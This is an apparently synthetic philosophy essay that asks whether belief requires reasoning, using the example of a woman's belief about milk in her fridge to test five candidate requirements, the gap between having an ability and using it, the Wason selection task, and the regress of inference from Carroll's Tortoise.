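# Whether belief requires reasoning, and the difference between being able to reason and doing so

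## Belief, reasoning and five possible requirements

In the philosophy of mind, to believe something is to take it to be true. Belief in this sense need not involve religious faith or long reflection. Most adults believe that they have heads, for example, though few think about it. People reason when they draw conclusions from their beliefs, and sometimes a conclusion leads them to give up a belief. Philosophers disagree about whether belief requires reasoning. Some hold that only something that reasons, or at least could reason, can have beliefs. Others think a creature might have beliefs without being able to reason at all. The answer affects whether we can attribute beliefs to infants, other animals and, more recently, computer systems that produce language. The question is hard to settle partly because "belief requires reasoning" can mean at least five different things.

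Ines opens the fridge at breakfast to get the butter, sees a full carton of milk, and goes to work. At six she walks past the dairy shelves in the supermarket and buys no milk because she believes there is milk at home. She took this to be true from breakfast on, even when she wasn't thinking about milk.

Ines believes that there is milk in the fridge. Philosophers usually classify a belief like hers as a propositional attitude, which is a stance that somebody takes towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief*, 2006). People can take different attitudes towards the same proposition. Ines's flatmate Tom may doubt that there is milk in the fridge, and a visitor who wants tea may hope that it is true.

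At two in the afternoon, Ines has a standing belief, one that she has while not thinking of it. If a colleague asks whether she needs anything from the shop and she thinks "no, there's milk", she makes a conscious judgement, which philosophers also call an occurrent belief. The judgement is over in a second, but the standing belief continues. Similarly, a woman who runs a six-minute mile does so, in one sense of the words, even while she is asleep. David Hume treated beliefs mainly as occurrences, and R. B. Braithwaite and Brie Gertler have partly followed him. On the strictest version of such a view, Ines at her desk has no belief about milk, only a readiness to form one. Standard usage counts standing beliefs as beliefs, since an adult can have only a handful of the things she believes in mind at once.

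### What counts as reasoning

Reasoning, loosely defined, is moving from claims one accepts to a further attitude because one treats those claims as supporting it. That attitude is often a new belief, but it can be an intention, such as Ines's intention to skip the dairy shelves. Valaris, in *Reasoning and Regress*, calls reasoning "a way of bringing one's beliefs in line with one's evidence", which is looser still, since looking in the fridge does that too. Bergamaschi Ganapini (2017) defines it more strictly, as an inferential process necessarily guided by the aim of reaching a sufficiently supported conclusion. How much a definition should require is disputed, but even the first definition excludes a good deal.

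The definition excludes the fridge. The thermostat registers the temperature and switches the compressor on, so the fridge processes information, but it does not accept one claim as support for another. The definition excludes much of what happens inside Ines for the same reason. When light from the carton reaches her eyes, her visual system has to turn a pattern of brightness into a perception of a solid object of a certain size. As seeing is ordinarily described, she does not treat anything as evidence for anything else during this process.

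One belief can also cause another without any reasoning. Suppose that thinking about the milk makes Ines glance at the fridge door, where she reads a note saying she has a dentist appointment on Friday. Her belief about the milk helps cause her belief about the appointment, but she does not reason from one to the other, because she does not regard the milk as evidence of the appointment.

### Three accounts of what a belief is

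Representationalists say that something in Ines's head represents there being milk in the fridge and plays a certain role in her mind. In Jerry Fodor's version, the representation is a sentence in an inner language. To be a belief, it must be both stored and ready for use in inferences where it is relevant, and in working out how to get what she wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept the representational picture.

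Dispositionalists hold that to believe there is milk is to have a pattern of dispositions to act and feel in certain ways. A person with this belief would say yes if someone asked whether there was milk, she would plan breakfast around it, and an empty shelf would surprise her. What is in her head matters only to the extent that it underlies what she would do and feel.

Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs that best make rational sense of what it does. On this view, Ines believes there is milk at home because that belief, together with a wish not to waste money, explains why she walks past the dairy shelves. The view's two best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Dennett accepted that it implies a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would have beliefs, while Davidson thought of the interpreter as someone making sense of a speaker's language.

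None of the three accounts settles whether belief requires reasoning. Fodor's version comes closest because it includes readiness for inference in the role that makes a representation a belief, but another representationalist could describe that role differently. A dispositionalist can count drawing conclusions among the dispositions that make up belief and still say that a creature with most of the others is close enough to count as a believer. An interpretationist requires behaviour that makes rational sense but leaves open what internal process produces it.

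### The five requirements

With *p* standing for any proposition, the claims that people have in mind when they say that belief requires reasoning are these.

1. The formation requirement: someone believes that *p* only if reasoning produced that belief.
2. The exercise requirement: a state is a belief that *p* only if its owner actually uses it in reasoning. A strict version demands that she be using it now, a lenient one that she use it at some time or other.
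3. The premise requirement: someone believes that *p* only if she has a disposition to reason from *p*.
4. The revision requirement: someone believes that *p* only if she is able to change that very belief in response to evidence against it.
5. The reflection requirement: someone believes anything at all only if she has the concept of belief, and so understands that a belief can be mistaken.

Ross and Schroeder (2011) defend the premise requirement in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*. They propose that believing *p* disposes a person to treat *p* as true in her reasoning. In practical reasoning, they take this to mean that she evaluates her options by the same procedure she would use to evaluate them on the condition that *p*. In the supermarket, Ines compares buying milk with not buying it. If she treats it as true that there is milk at home, buying gets her a carton she does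 not need, and she leaves the chance that Tom has finished the carton at home out of the comparison. If she instead gave that chance three per cent and included it, she would probably still buy nothing, but she would be treating it as very likely, rather than as true, that there is milk at home.

Ross and Schroeder add that the disposition is defeasible, meaning that other things can override it. If a baby's night feed depended on the carton, Ines might well ring Tom before leaving the shop, and on their account she could do so while still believing there was milk. Bergamaschi Ganapini makes a stronger claim than the premise requirement. On her view, believing a proposition is having a disposition to use it as a default premise, whereas the requirement says only that every belief comes with that disposition.

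Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, defends the revision requirement. On her version, a believer must be able to revise the belief with the psychological mechanisms and skills she has now, so an ability she might gain through years of therapy does not count. She does not have to use the ability, so a stubborn person who could change her mind but never does still has beliefs. If a person lacks the ability, Helton says, her state is something other than a belief, perhaps a supposition or a pretence.

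The reflection requirement comes from Davidson, who argued that having a belief requires having the concept of belief, and that having this concept requires language. Someone who fails the requirement has no beliefs at all. The other four requirements apply to each state separately, so a person could fail the revision requirement for one cherished conviction and keep all her other beliefs.

All five are requirements for having a belief, rather than for believing well. Nick Zangwill holds that it is part of the essence of belief that if we believe *p*, and believe that *p* implies *q*, we should believe *q*. A person who breaks that rule is doing something wrong but can still be a believer. If one of the five requirements is correct, a person who does not meet it has no belief.

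### How the requirements come apart

Variations on Ines's morning show that one of these claims can be false while another is true. Each variation describes someone who fails to meet a requirement but still seems to believe that there is milk. A defender of the requirement can always reply that she does not really believe it. So the cases don't settle which requirements are true, but they show what a defender of each one must accept.

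The breakfast scene is a problem for the formation requirement. Ines saw the milk, and unless seeing is a hidden kind of reasoning, she did not form her belief by reasoning. But she can reason from the belief, and she would drop it if she saw an empty shelf. So her case gives no reason to give up the premise requirement or the revision requirement.

Tacit beliefs are a similar case. Ines has presumably never asked herself whether the fridge holds fewer than fifty cartons of milk, yet she would agree at once if asked. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a tacit belief as something a person has never considered but would have assented to, and on the representationalist picture Ines could easily derive its content from what she already believes. If this is a belief, no reasoning has produced it so far. The case for calling it one is that she could easily infer it, so tacit beliefs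 seem to depend on an ability to reason to them, which the person has not yet used.

Suppose that Ines never gets to the supermarket. She eats out with a friend, and by the time she comes home Tom has finished the milk and told her so. For about fourteen hours she believed that there was milk in the fridge, and she never reasoned with that belief. If that description is right, even the lenient exercise requirement is false. The premise requirement could still be true, because a capacity (what a thing is able to do) or a disposition can exist unused. It is harder to accept the exercise requirement while rejecting the premise requirement. If every believer must actually reason from what she believes, then every believer must be able to, which is much of what the premise requirement says.

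Someone can meet either the premise requirement or the revision requirement without meeting the other. Suppose Ines has a strange fixation on there being milk in the fridge. She uses this belief to plan pancakes and to work out that she need not go shopping, but nothing can change her mind, even opening the fridge and seeing the bare shelf. She meets the premise requirement and fails the revision requirement. Now suppose instead that Ines says "yes, there's milk" when someone asks and reaches for the carton when she is thirsty, and stops doing both as soon as she sees that the milk has gone, but can never combine this belief with her others to reach a conclusion. She meets the revision requirement because she responds to evidence, but fails the premise requirement because she has no disposition to reason from the belief.

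The obvious case for testing the reflection requirement is a two-year-old who has seen the milk carton, goes to the fridge for it and looks elsewhere when it is not there. Many developmental psychologists think that children do not recognise that beliefs can be false until they are three or older, though others dispute this. If two-year-olds do not recognise that beliefs can be false, but this child believes that there is milk in the fridge, then the reflection requirement is false, though the other four may still be true.

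### The view that no reasoning is needed

An opposing view is that belief requires no capacity for reasoning. On this view, a creature that picks up from its surroundings that there is milk in the fridge, retains that information and acts on it believes that there is milk, even if it could never draw a conclusion from anything. Anyone who holds this view must reject the formation, exercise and premise requirements, because a creature would have to be able to reason to meet any of them. The revision requirement is easier to accept, provided that noticing an empty shelf and changing one's mind need not count as reasoning.

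One motive for resisting the view is the thought that beliefs are intelligent states, and that only states that figure in speech and conscious judgement are intelligent enough to be beliefs. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that this is a mistake, and that verbal states are less sophisticated than the argument requires. Without this motive, it is easier to count a state as a belief based on what its owner does, though this does not show that belief is possible without reasoning.

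Functionalism, which defines a mental state by its typical causes and effects, also gives the view some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four causal connections that philosophers often take to be characteristic of belief. Thinking about propositions from which *p* plainly follows leads to believing *p*; looking at a thing in good light leads to beliefs about how it looks; believing that an action will bring about something one wants leads to an intention to act; and believing *p* leads to saying so when one is sincere. Brian Loar, one of the few to work out such connections in any detail, emphasized perception and action rather than inference and speech.

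This view seems to allow belief without reasoning, but the third connection may itself involve reasoning. A creature that believes there is milk in the fridge, and wants milk, may form an intention to open the fridge. By the loose definition, this is a small piece of reasoning if the creature treats the belief as supporting what it sets out to do. Defenders of the view have to say that a belief can guide action without the creature treating it as support for anything.

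Fred Dretske's theory of representation suggests how such guidance might work. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, these magnets guide the bacteria down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. Dretske counted this as representation but not as belief. For belief, he required many such systems, integrated with one another, acquired partly through associative learning and ready to guide behaviour. He did not list reasoning as a requirement. He also thought that exactly how rich the arrangement must be was a question about how to use the word "belief".

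Some of the dispute may be verbal in that way, but probably not all of it. People who hear that Ines believes there is milk at home expect her not only to walk past the dairy shelves, but also to conclude, if she learns that a recipe needs milk, that she can make it tonight. If the premise requirement is true, every belief comes with some disposition of that kind, whoever or whatever has it. If belief needs no reasoning, someone who knows what a creature believes must still find out whether it can draw a conclusion.

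## Being able to reason and actually reasoning

While Ines sleeps, she draws no conclusions, but nobody thinks she has lost the ability to reason. If belief requires only that ability, she keeps her beliefs overnight, but if it requires actual reasoning, she loses them every time she falls asleep. To choose between these views, it helps to know what it means to have an ability without using it.

### Aristotle's three stages

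In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguished three senses in which someone can be called a knower. A person who has never studied grammar is a knower in a thin sense, because human beings can learn grammar. Someone who has learned it is a knower in a fuller sense, even while thinking about something else. Someone who is now recognising a particular letter as an A is a knower in the fullest sense.

The untaught person and the grammarian at dinner both have an ability they are not using, but the untaught person must first be changed by repeated instruction, while the grammarian can start whenever she likes, as long as nothing outside her gets in the way. Aristotle thought it wrong to say that she alters when she starts, just as a builder does not alter by building a house. He added that whatever takes her from having the knowledge to using it should not be called teaching. The commentator John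 Bowin calls the untaught person's change a "first transition", as opposed to the step from knowing to contemplating. Earlier in *De Anima* (*On the Soul*), Aristotle compares sleep to having knowledge without exercising it.

The same stages apply to reasoning. A newborn who cannot yet draw conclusions is like the person who has had no grammar lessons, and Ines asleep is like the grammarian at dinner. If a doctor sedates Ines for an operation, an alarm clock won't start her reasoning again, because the drug has to wear off first. Once it has, she reasons as well as she did the day before, without any lessons, so the drug stopped her from using the ability but didn't remove it.

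Now suppose that a disease destroys the parts of Ines's brain that reasoning depends on. She might look just like a sedated patient, but her ability to reason would not return when a drug wore off. She would have to acquire it again, and her brain, unlike a newborn's, may not be able to. The case of Numan, a brain-damaged believer discussed below, raises the question of whether someone in that state could still believe anything.

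This suggests a rough test for whether a person who isn't reasoning still has the ability. She has it if she would reason again once she woke up or a drug wore off, and she has lost it if she would first have to relearn it or grow new tissue. Some recoveries fall in between. When a stroke patient gets her speech back over months of practice, there may be no definite answer to whether she regained access to an old ability or built a new one.

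### Why "she would if you asked her" is not a definition

A quicker way to define an ability is by what would happen in a test. A vase is fragile if it would break when struck, and Ines can reason if she would draw conclusions when prompted. Philosophers call this the conditional analysis. In its general form, a thing has a disposition to respond in a certain way to a trigger if and only if it would respond that way if the trigger occurred. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, describe this analysis as fairly standard until the early 1990s. There are counterexamples in which a thing has the disposition but would not respond to the trigger, and others in which it would respond but lacks the disposition.

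A vase in bubble wrap survives being dropped on the kitchen floor, but it is still fragile. Mark Johnston gave a version of this example in 1992, with a carefully packaged glass, and philosophers now say that the packaging masks the fragility. *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans* (2017) describes a more extravagant case, a planet called PureWater where the inhabitants have membranes that close around a sugar cube the instant it goes under water, and beams of radiation that knock stray molecules back into place. Sugar never dissolves there, but it would be odd to conclude that it is not soluble, since dispositions show themselves only when other things are equal, and on PureWater they never are.

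C. B. Martin described a case in which an object loses a disposition as soon as it is tested. A live wire is fitted with a device that cuts the current as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire is live until then, but no current flows into the conductor. Martin also described the reverse case, in which the device makes a dead wire live on contact. The conditional "if a conductor touched the wire, current would flow" is then true, even though the wire is not live before contact.

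David Lewis tried to repair the analysis by asking what would happen if the thing kept, for long enough, whatever property underlies its disposition. This solves the problem of Martin's wires. Alexander Bird replied with the example of an antidote. Someone who swallows poison and takes the antidote in time survives, though the poison may have kept every property that made it lethal. No repair has won general agreement since.

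Beliefs are easy to mask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but wouldn't say so if asked, because it would be dangerous. Rose and Schaffer discuss Kate, a student who has memorised the year in which Queen Elizabeth died. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, Kate panics and her mind goes blank. She writes "1603", which is right, but feels that she is only guessing.

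Kate seems to know the answer, and some philosophers have concluded that a person can know something without believing it. Rose and Schaffer disagree, holding that Kate believes throughout that the queen died in 1603 and that the panic masks the belief. She stored the date when she studied, her correct answer is presumably no accident, and she will probably recall it easily later that day.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel gave people this story and four like it, and found that most respondents said the person knew, while only a minority said she believed. In their own surveys, Rose and Schaffer reworded the questions to bring out the sense of "belief" that means information available to the mind, and the result reversed. This shows that "believe" has more than one ordinary sense, but it can't show that Kate's belief survived the panic. Her studying and her picking the right year out of hundreds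 are better evidence that it did.

The idea of masking is open to abuse, because anyone can credit a creature with an ability it never shows by saying that something is masking it. Some philosophers claim that people with delusions have a masked ability to respond to evidence, as discussed below. Such a claim needs support other than the missing behaviour. With the vase, the support is that other vases made of the same glass break.

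A belief can show itself in many ways. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* quotes Gilbert Ryle, who described believing that the ice is dangerously thin as being ready to say so to oneself and others, to agree when other people say it, and so on. Something that blocks one of these may not block the others. Fear stops the Muscovite from speaking, but he can still disapprove in private. If a supposed belief never showed itself in any way, and nothing else suggested that it was there, calling it masked would give us no reason to think the person had it.

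The word "can" is also ambiguous. Alfred Mele once remarked that he was able to golf, though he hadn't for years, but that he wasn't able to golf just then, because he was in his office and it was too small for a golf course. He had the general ability to golf but couldn't use it at that moment. Ines asleep, Ines sedated and Kate in her last minute are in the same position with respect to some of their reasoning. If believers had to be able to reason here and now, these people would believe almost nothing. So anyone who says that belief requires the ability to reason should mean the general ability. This still requires more than Aristotle's thin sense, in which a newborn is already a reasoner because she may become one.

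### Beliefs that nobody uses

On the strict version of the exercise requirement, people have no beliefs while asleep and very few while awake. Rose and Schaffer point out that a normal adult has known continuously since early childhood that 7 + 5 = 12, though she has consciously thought it only now and then. On the strict version, she would have stopped believing it thousands of times and started again each time it came up, usually without any new evidence. The natural explanation for how easily it comes back to her is that she believed it all along.

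A defender could keep the word "belief" for the conscious episode. *Does Hume Hold a Dispositional Account of Belief?* (Marušić, 2020) quotes a definition in which Hume seems to do this, calling a belief a lively idea related to a present impression. But whatever we call it, the lasting state explains why Ines walks past the dairy shelves without a thought about milk, and it is what people usually ask about when they want to know what she believes.

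The case in which Tom finished the milk before Ines could reason about it was already a problem for the lenient version. An American who never travels may likewise believe that there is at least one church in Nice (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and die without having concluded anything from that belief.

A defender might deny that these are beliefs, but then later events would settle what someone believed earlier, which they can't do. Suppose that Kai reads on Monday that garden snails are hermaphrodites, and first uses this on Friday, to work out that any two of them could breed. Kai's neighbour reads the same page the same day, but is killed by a bus on Thursday without having used it. On the lenient version, Kai believed on Tuesday that garden snails are hermaphrodites and the neighbour did not, even if their minds were alike that day in every relevant respect.

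The defender might say instead that the neighbour was using the belief all along without noticing. If that means the neighbour was unconsciously drawing inferences about snails, we would need evidence of them. If it means only that the neighbour was ready to draw such inferences, the defender has given up the exercise requirement and adopted the premise requirement.

The exercise requirement also reverses the order of explanation. People reason from suppositions as well as from beliefs. Ines might suppose, to please Tom, that the fridge is empty, and work out what they would eat. Her reasoning about the milk is different because she already took it to be true that there was milk. Her belief explains why she reasons from it as she does, so the reasoning can't be what makes it a belief.

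### Being able to conclude something is not yet believing it

People don't already believe everything they are able to infer. Suppose that Ines's milk carton has "4 March" printed on the lid. She reads the date at breakfast and knows that today is 6 March, but she never infers that the milk is out of date. Ines is fussy about old milk, yet that evening she pours some into her tea without sniffing it. When Tom points at the lid, she is surprised and tips the tea away.

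Ines could have worked out in a second that the milk was past its date. But she didn't believe it while she was pouring, or she would at least have sniffed the milk. This is awkward for Dennett's suggestion, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that implicitly believing something may only require being able to derive it swiftly from one's explicit beliefs. Her tacit belief that the fridge holds fewer than fifty cartons is different because her behavior already fits it. She would be astonished to open the door and find fifty.

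Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) distinguishes beliefs a person already has, and only needs to retrieve when the subject comes up, from a readiness to form beliefs she does not yet have. Audi calls the first dispositional beliefs and the second dispositions to believe. Before Tom points at the lid, Ines has dispositional beliefs about the date on it and about today's date, but only a disposition to believe that the milk is past its date.

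Asking someone a question is therefore a poor way to tell which of the two she has. If Tom had asked "Is that milk still in date?", Ines would have stopped, thought and said no. Her answer would have been sincere, but she would have formed the belief while answering. Martin's dead wire is similar, since touching it makes it live.

It is less clear how much of what we ordinarily call belief is only a disposition to believe. Rose and Schaffer hold that people believe many truths of basic arithmetic they have never considered, and that a normal human being may well have infinitely many such beliefs. Audi's distinction suggests counting fewer. Ines could work out on paper that 4,817 + 2,306 = 7,123, but she would want to do so before betting on it. Many cases lie between this sum and "fewer than fifty cartons". Since swiftness is a matter of degree, the border is bound to be blurred, though Ines's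 tea is on one side of it.

There is also a more general reason why being able to infer something can't be enough for believing it. If people believed whatever they could infer in one easy step from what they already believe, they would also believe whatever was one easy step from that, and so on without end. Even a long proof in arithmetic breaks down into easy steps, so anyone who believed the axioms would believe every theorem, including those no one has proved yet. Dennett's suggestion avoids this result because it counts only what can be quickly derived from explicit beliefs, though it still gives the wrong answer about the tea.

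Closure is the principle that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. It fails for short inferences as well as long ones. Lewis, one of the best logicians among twentieth-century philosophers, recalled that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these claims rule out the third. Language models also miss short inferences, as discussed below.

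Some theories of belief make closure hard to avoid. Robert Stalnaker identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Mathematical truths are true in every possible world, so on this view they all have the same content, and anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 also believes that the cosine of 0 is 1. Stalnaker tries to avoid this result by saying that mathematical beliefs are really about sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers follow him.

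How far closure fails may also depend on how the mind stores beliefs. If beliefs are like sentences, changing one to put a mountain five kilometres further north leaves the others as they were until the person infers what follows. If they are more like maps, the same change also alters the mountain's distance from the coast and the direction of the walk to the oasis, so a person might believe many consequences without having inferred them. But maps make it hard to explain how anyone could be as muddled as Lewis was about Nassau Street, unless he had several inconsistent maps.

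None of this counts against the premise requirement, because a disposition to draw conclusions need not lead her to draw all of them, or even the obvious ones. But if ordinary people regularly fail to draw an obvious conclusion, their disposition to draw conclusions may be weak.

### Four cards on a table

The best-known evidence on this comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and know that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

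The answer is the A and the 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, because the rule allows even numbers behind consonants. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students Wason tested got it right, while 46 per cent chose the A and the 4 and 33 per cent chose the A alone. According to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, very few people gave a completely correct answer even after Wason explained, with examples, that "if vowel, then even" does not mean "if even, then vowel".

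Participants are testing the rule, so they don't need to believe it. But most of them would presumably agree that a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other would break it. They can also see that one card shows a 7. It follows that this card could break the rule, but most participants don't reach that conclusion, at least not in time to choose the card.

People do much better when the rule is about drinking. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine they were police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and each card showed a person's drink on one side and age on the other. If the four cards show beer, Coke, 22 and 16, the officer has to check the beer drinker's age and the sixteen-year-old's drink, which correspond to the A and the 7. Nautilus puts the success rate at 75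 per cent.

Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments and found the same pattern. They sorted the rules into abstract ones like Wason's, everyday ones about topics such as destinations and means of transport, and deontic ones about what people must or may do. They then looked at the four most common selections, one of which is the correct pair.

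| Kind of rule | Experiments | Correct pair, as a share of the four commonest selections |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 104 | 19% |
| Everyday | 44 | 29% |
| Deontic | 80 | 64% |

These percentages leave out people who made some other selection, so the share of all participants who were right must be lower. The gap between abstract and deontic rules is still very large.

### One ability or several

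One possible explanation for the gap is that people have a general ability to look for counterexamples, which a rule about drinking prompts them to use and a rule about letters does not. Another is that the drinking rule engages a different, more specialized ability, and the general one is weak or absent.

Griggs and Cox suggested that a familiar setting helps by reminding people of the answer, as when a Florida student who knows the drinking rule remembers who breaks it. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* describes how, in their experiments, rules about travel and postage that had helped British participants did not help American ones. The British had grown up with a cheaper rate for unsealed envelopes. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because some rules help even when they are new to the participant.

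Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed that humans have evolved a mechanism for detecting cheats, which operates when a rule has the form "if you take the benefit, you must meet the requirement", as in "if you drive my car, you have to fill up afterwards". Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys (2013), in *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, tested this with two unfamiliar stories, only one of which involved a social exchange. They scored each participant from −2 to +2, adding a point for each of the two right cards chosen and subtracting one for each wrong card. The average was 1.17 for the exchange story and 0.38 for the other.

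If cheat detection is a separate mechanism that runs by itself, keeping people's minds busy should not disrupt it. Van Lier and colleagues tested this in their third experiment, with 281 students. After reading the story, half of the students saw a pattern of four dots for under a second and had to remember it while choosing cards. Remembering the dots lowered scores on the ordinary story but made no detectable difference to scores on the exchange story.

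This fits the idea of a special mechanism, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The difference between the two effects only just reached significance (*p* < .05). Distraction also tends to impair performance less on easy tasks than on hard ones, even when both use the same ability. In the first experiment, scores on a short test of reflective thinking correlated with performance on the ordinary story (*r* = .38) but not significantly with performance on the exchange story (*r* = .16). With about 55 people in each group, the difference between these correlations could easily be due to chance. In 2011, Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues gave 112 people a 70-item version of the task and found the opposite pattern, with general intelligence mattering more for social and other evolutionarily familiar problems than for arbitrary ones.

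Cosmides's supporters also point to rules with the parts switched, such as "if you fill up the car, you may drive it". The cheat is then someone who drove without filling up, and looking for her means turning over cards that strict logic does not call for. But people often take this rule to mean that they may drive only if they fill up. On that reading, those cards are also the logically correct ones, and a general ability to reason would find them.

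The two versions of the puzzle are also hard to compare because they set different tasks. With the letters and numbers, participants have to find out whether a rule is true, while in the bar they have to find out who is breaking a rule that is already law. *A cheater-detection module?*, a critique of the evolutionary reading, draws the contrast between descriptive and deontic rules in general, rather than between cheating and everything else. People may do better in the bar simply because the instructions tell them to look for violations, the step they miss with the letters and numbers.

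Ragni and colleagues favour an account of this more general kind. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) summarises their theory, in which intuition leads people to select cards that match the rule and deliberation leads them to look for counterexamples. Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason had found some support for this in 1970, when they let people make a series of choices and see the result each time. Nearly everyone began with the cards that matched the rule, soon saw that the others could refute it, and then picked all of the others. People who can do this after a few rounds of feedback probably had the ability when they started. But people can also learn from practice, so the result does not settle Aristotle's question of whether they were learning or only starting to use an ability they already had.

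The evidence favours a general ability that people often fail to use, though it doesn't exclude a special one alongside it. Van Lier and colleagues also cite patients with damage to the limbic system who had trouble specifically with reasoning about social exchange, which a single general ability does not easily explain. If there are several abilities, someone might be ready to reason from a belief when she is looking for cheats but unable to when she is looking at cards. A defender of the premise requirement would then have to say how many kinds of reasoning a believer must be ready for.

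## Whether beliefs must be formed by reasoning

Under the formation requirement, Ines believes there is milk in the fridge only if reasoning produced that belief. If reasoning means thinking something like "that carton is full, so we have milk", it probably didn't. But in a looser sense, reasoning includes what her visual system did when it used a pattern of light to identify a solid object on the shelf. In that sense, reasoning contributes to every belief people form by seeing.

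### Taking one thing to support another

In *What is inference?*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012) defends a strict use of the word "inference". In his example, someone wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that the streets are wet if it rained, concludes that they are wet, and chooses shoes accordingly. Boghossian asks what makes this an inference rather than three thoughts in a row.

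The note about the dentist showed that a series of thoughts isn't reasoning just because the earlier ones cause the last. Requiring the thoughts to cause one another directly would exclude that case, where the chain of causes ran through the kitchen, but it still wouldn't be enough. Boghossian describes a gloomy man who, whenever he notices that he is having fun, immediately thinks of how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second directly, but he doesn't infer the second from the first.

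Boghossian, adapting a remark of Gottlob Frege's, says that the gloomy man does not take the fact that he is having fun to support the claim about suffering. The man therefore fails to meet what Boghossian calls the taking condition, which says that to infer something, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. The thinker can be wrong about the support, so bad reasoning still counts as reasoning.

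Boghossian has two further arguments for the condition. If we tell a scientist that her conclusion doesn't strictly follow from her data, she may shrug, but a mathematician who hears the same about a proof will be upset. The obvious explanation is that they took their premises to support their conclusions in different ways. The second argument concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians over three centuries to prove. It seems impossible, not just unwise, for an ordinary person to infer it in one step from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Boghossian thinks this is because no ordinary person could see the axioms as supporting the theorem without going through the proof. This argument is weaker than the one about the gloomy man, since we could also explain the impossibility by saying that ordinary people have no tendency to move from the axioms to the theorem.

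### What the Tortoise wouldn't accept

Taking one thing to support another sounds like having a belief about the two. If it is a belief, and the thinker uses it as a further premise, then no inference can ever finish. The argument for this comes from a comic dialogue of 1895 by Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a small piece of geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
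- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and asks Achilles to force him by logic to accept Z. Achilles points out that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise says that this is a further claim, which a reader might not have accepted yet. He will accept it if Achilles writes it in his notebook as C. He now accepts A, B and C.

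Achilles thinks he has won, but the Tortoise still hasn't accepted Z. When Achilles says that Z must be true if A, B and C are, the Tortoise has him write that down too, as D. The claim that Z must be true if A, B, C and D are true becomes E. Months later, they have reached step one thousand and one. The Tortoise accepts each new claim, but this never helps, because accepting the claim is not the same as concluding Z.

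The person choosing shoes has the same problem if taking the premises to support the conclusion means adding a premise. He believes that it rained, and that if it rained, the streets are wet. Suppose he also needs to believe that if both of those are true, the streets are wet. That belief is a third premise, so he needs a fourth to get from those three to the conclusion. Each new premise requires another, and he never concludes that the streets are wet.

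Boghossian objects to treating the extra belief as a background belief rather than a premise. The difference between the two is that a conclusion is based on its premises, and we were trying to explain what it is to base a conclusion on something. He also doubts that children have such beliefs. A boy called Luke, playing hide-and-seek, sees Drew's bicycle against a tree and concludes that Drew must be behind the hedge, since he would not have left his bicycle at his hiding place. Luke seems to be reasoning, though he may have no concept of a premise or of one claim following from another.

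### Replies to the regress

Boghossian once thought the problem insoluble. By 2018, in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, he had come to think it has a solution, because people can both come to take one thing to support another and act on this without further inference. In simple cases, he says, it just strikes people that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. To explain how this can guide them, he compares them to a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. When the ball comes to her left, her intention controls her arm without any inference.

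Most everyday inferences happen too quickly for people to notice themselves taking the premises to support the conclusion. Boghossian says that people do this tacitly, the way someone who has learned the steps for unlocking a phone follows them while thinking about something else.

The tennis player example does show that a general intention can produce a particular response without a further inference. But if that is possible, it is unclear why the premises can't produce the conclusion on their own. Valaris raises a similar question against a related view, on which a reasoner first comes to believe that she ought to accept the conclusion. Boghossian would answer that, unless the reasoner takes the premises to support the conclusion, nothing distinguishes the person choosing shoes from the gloomy man. The dispute therefore depends on whether something simpler could distinguish them.

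Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, says that to reason is to follow a rule, and that to follow a rule is to act on a disposition. The reasoner is disposed to move from the premises to the conclusion, and for the move to seem right to her. By "seeming right", Broome means an attitude that includes being open to correction, rather than a feeling. Someone asked what nine sixes are may say 54 without thinking, but she can check by taking 6 from 60, and she would withdraw her answer if the check gave a different number. If she were asked for a random number and said 125, she would have nothing to check it against.

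The reasoner doesn't use the seeming rightness of her move as a premise, so no regress starts. Luke can reason too, since he needs only a readiness to think again, not a concept of support. Broome compares reasoning to the game of not stepping on the lines in the pavement. Stepping on a line seems wrong to the player, even if he doesn't think there is any reason to avoid the lines. If we asked the gloomy man to check his move from the thought about fun to the thought about suffering, he presumably wouldn't know what to check.

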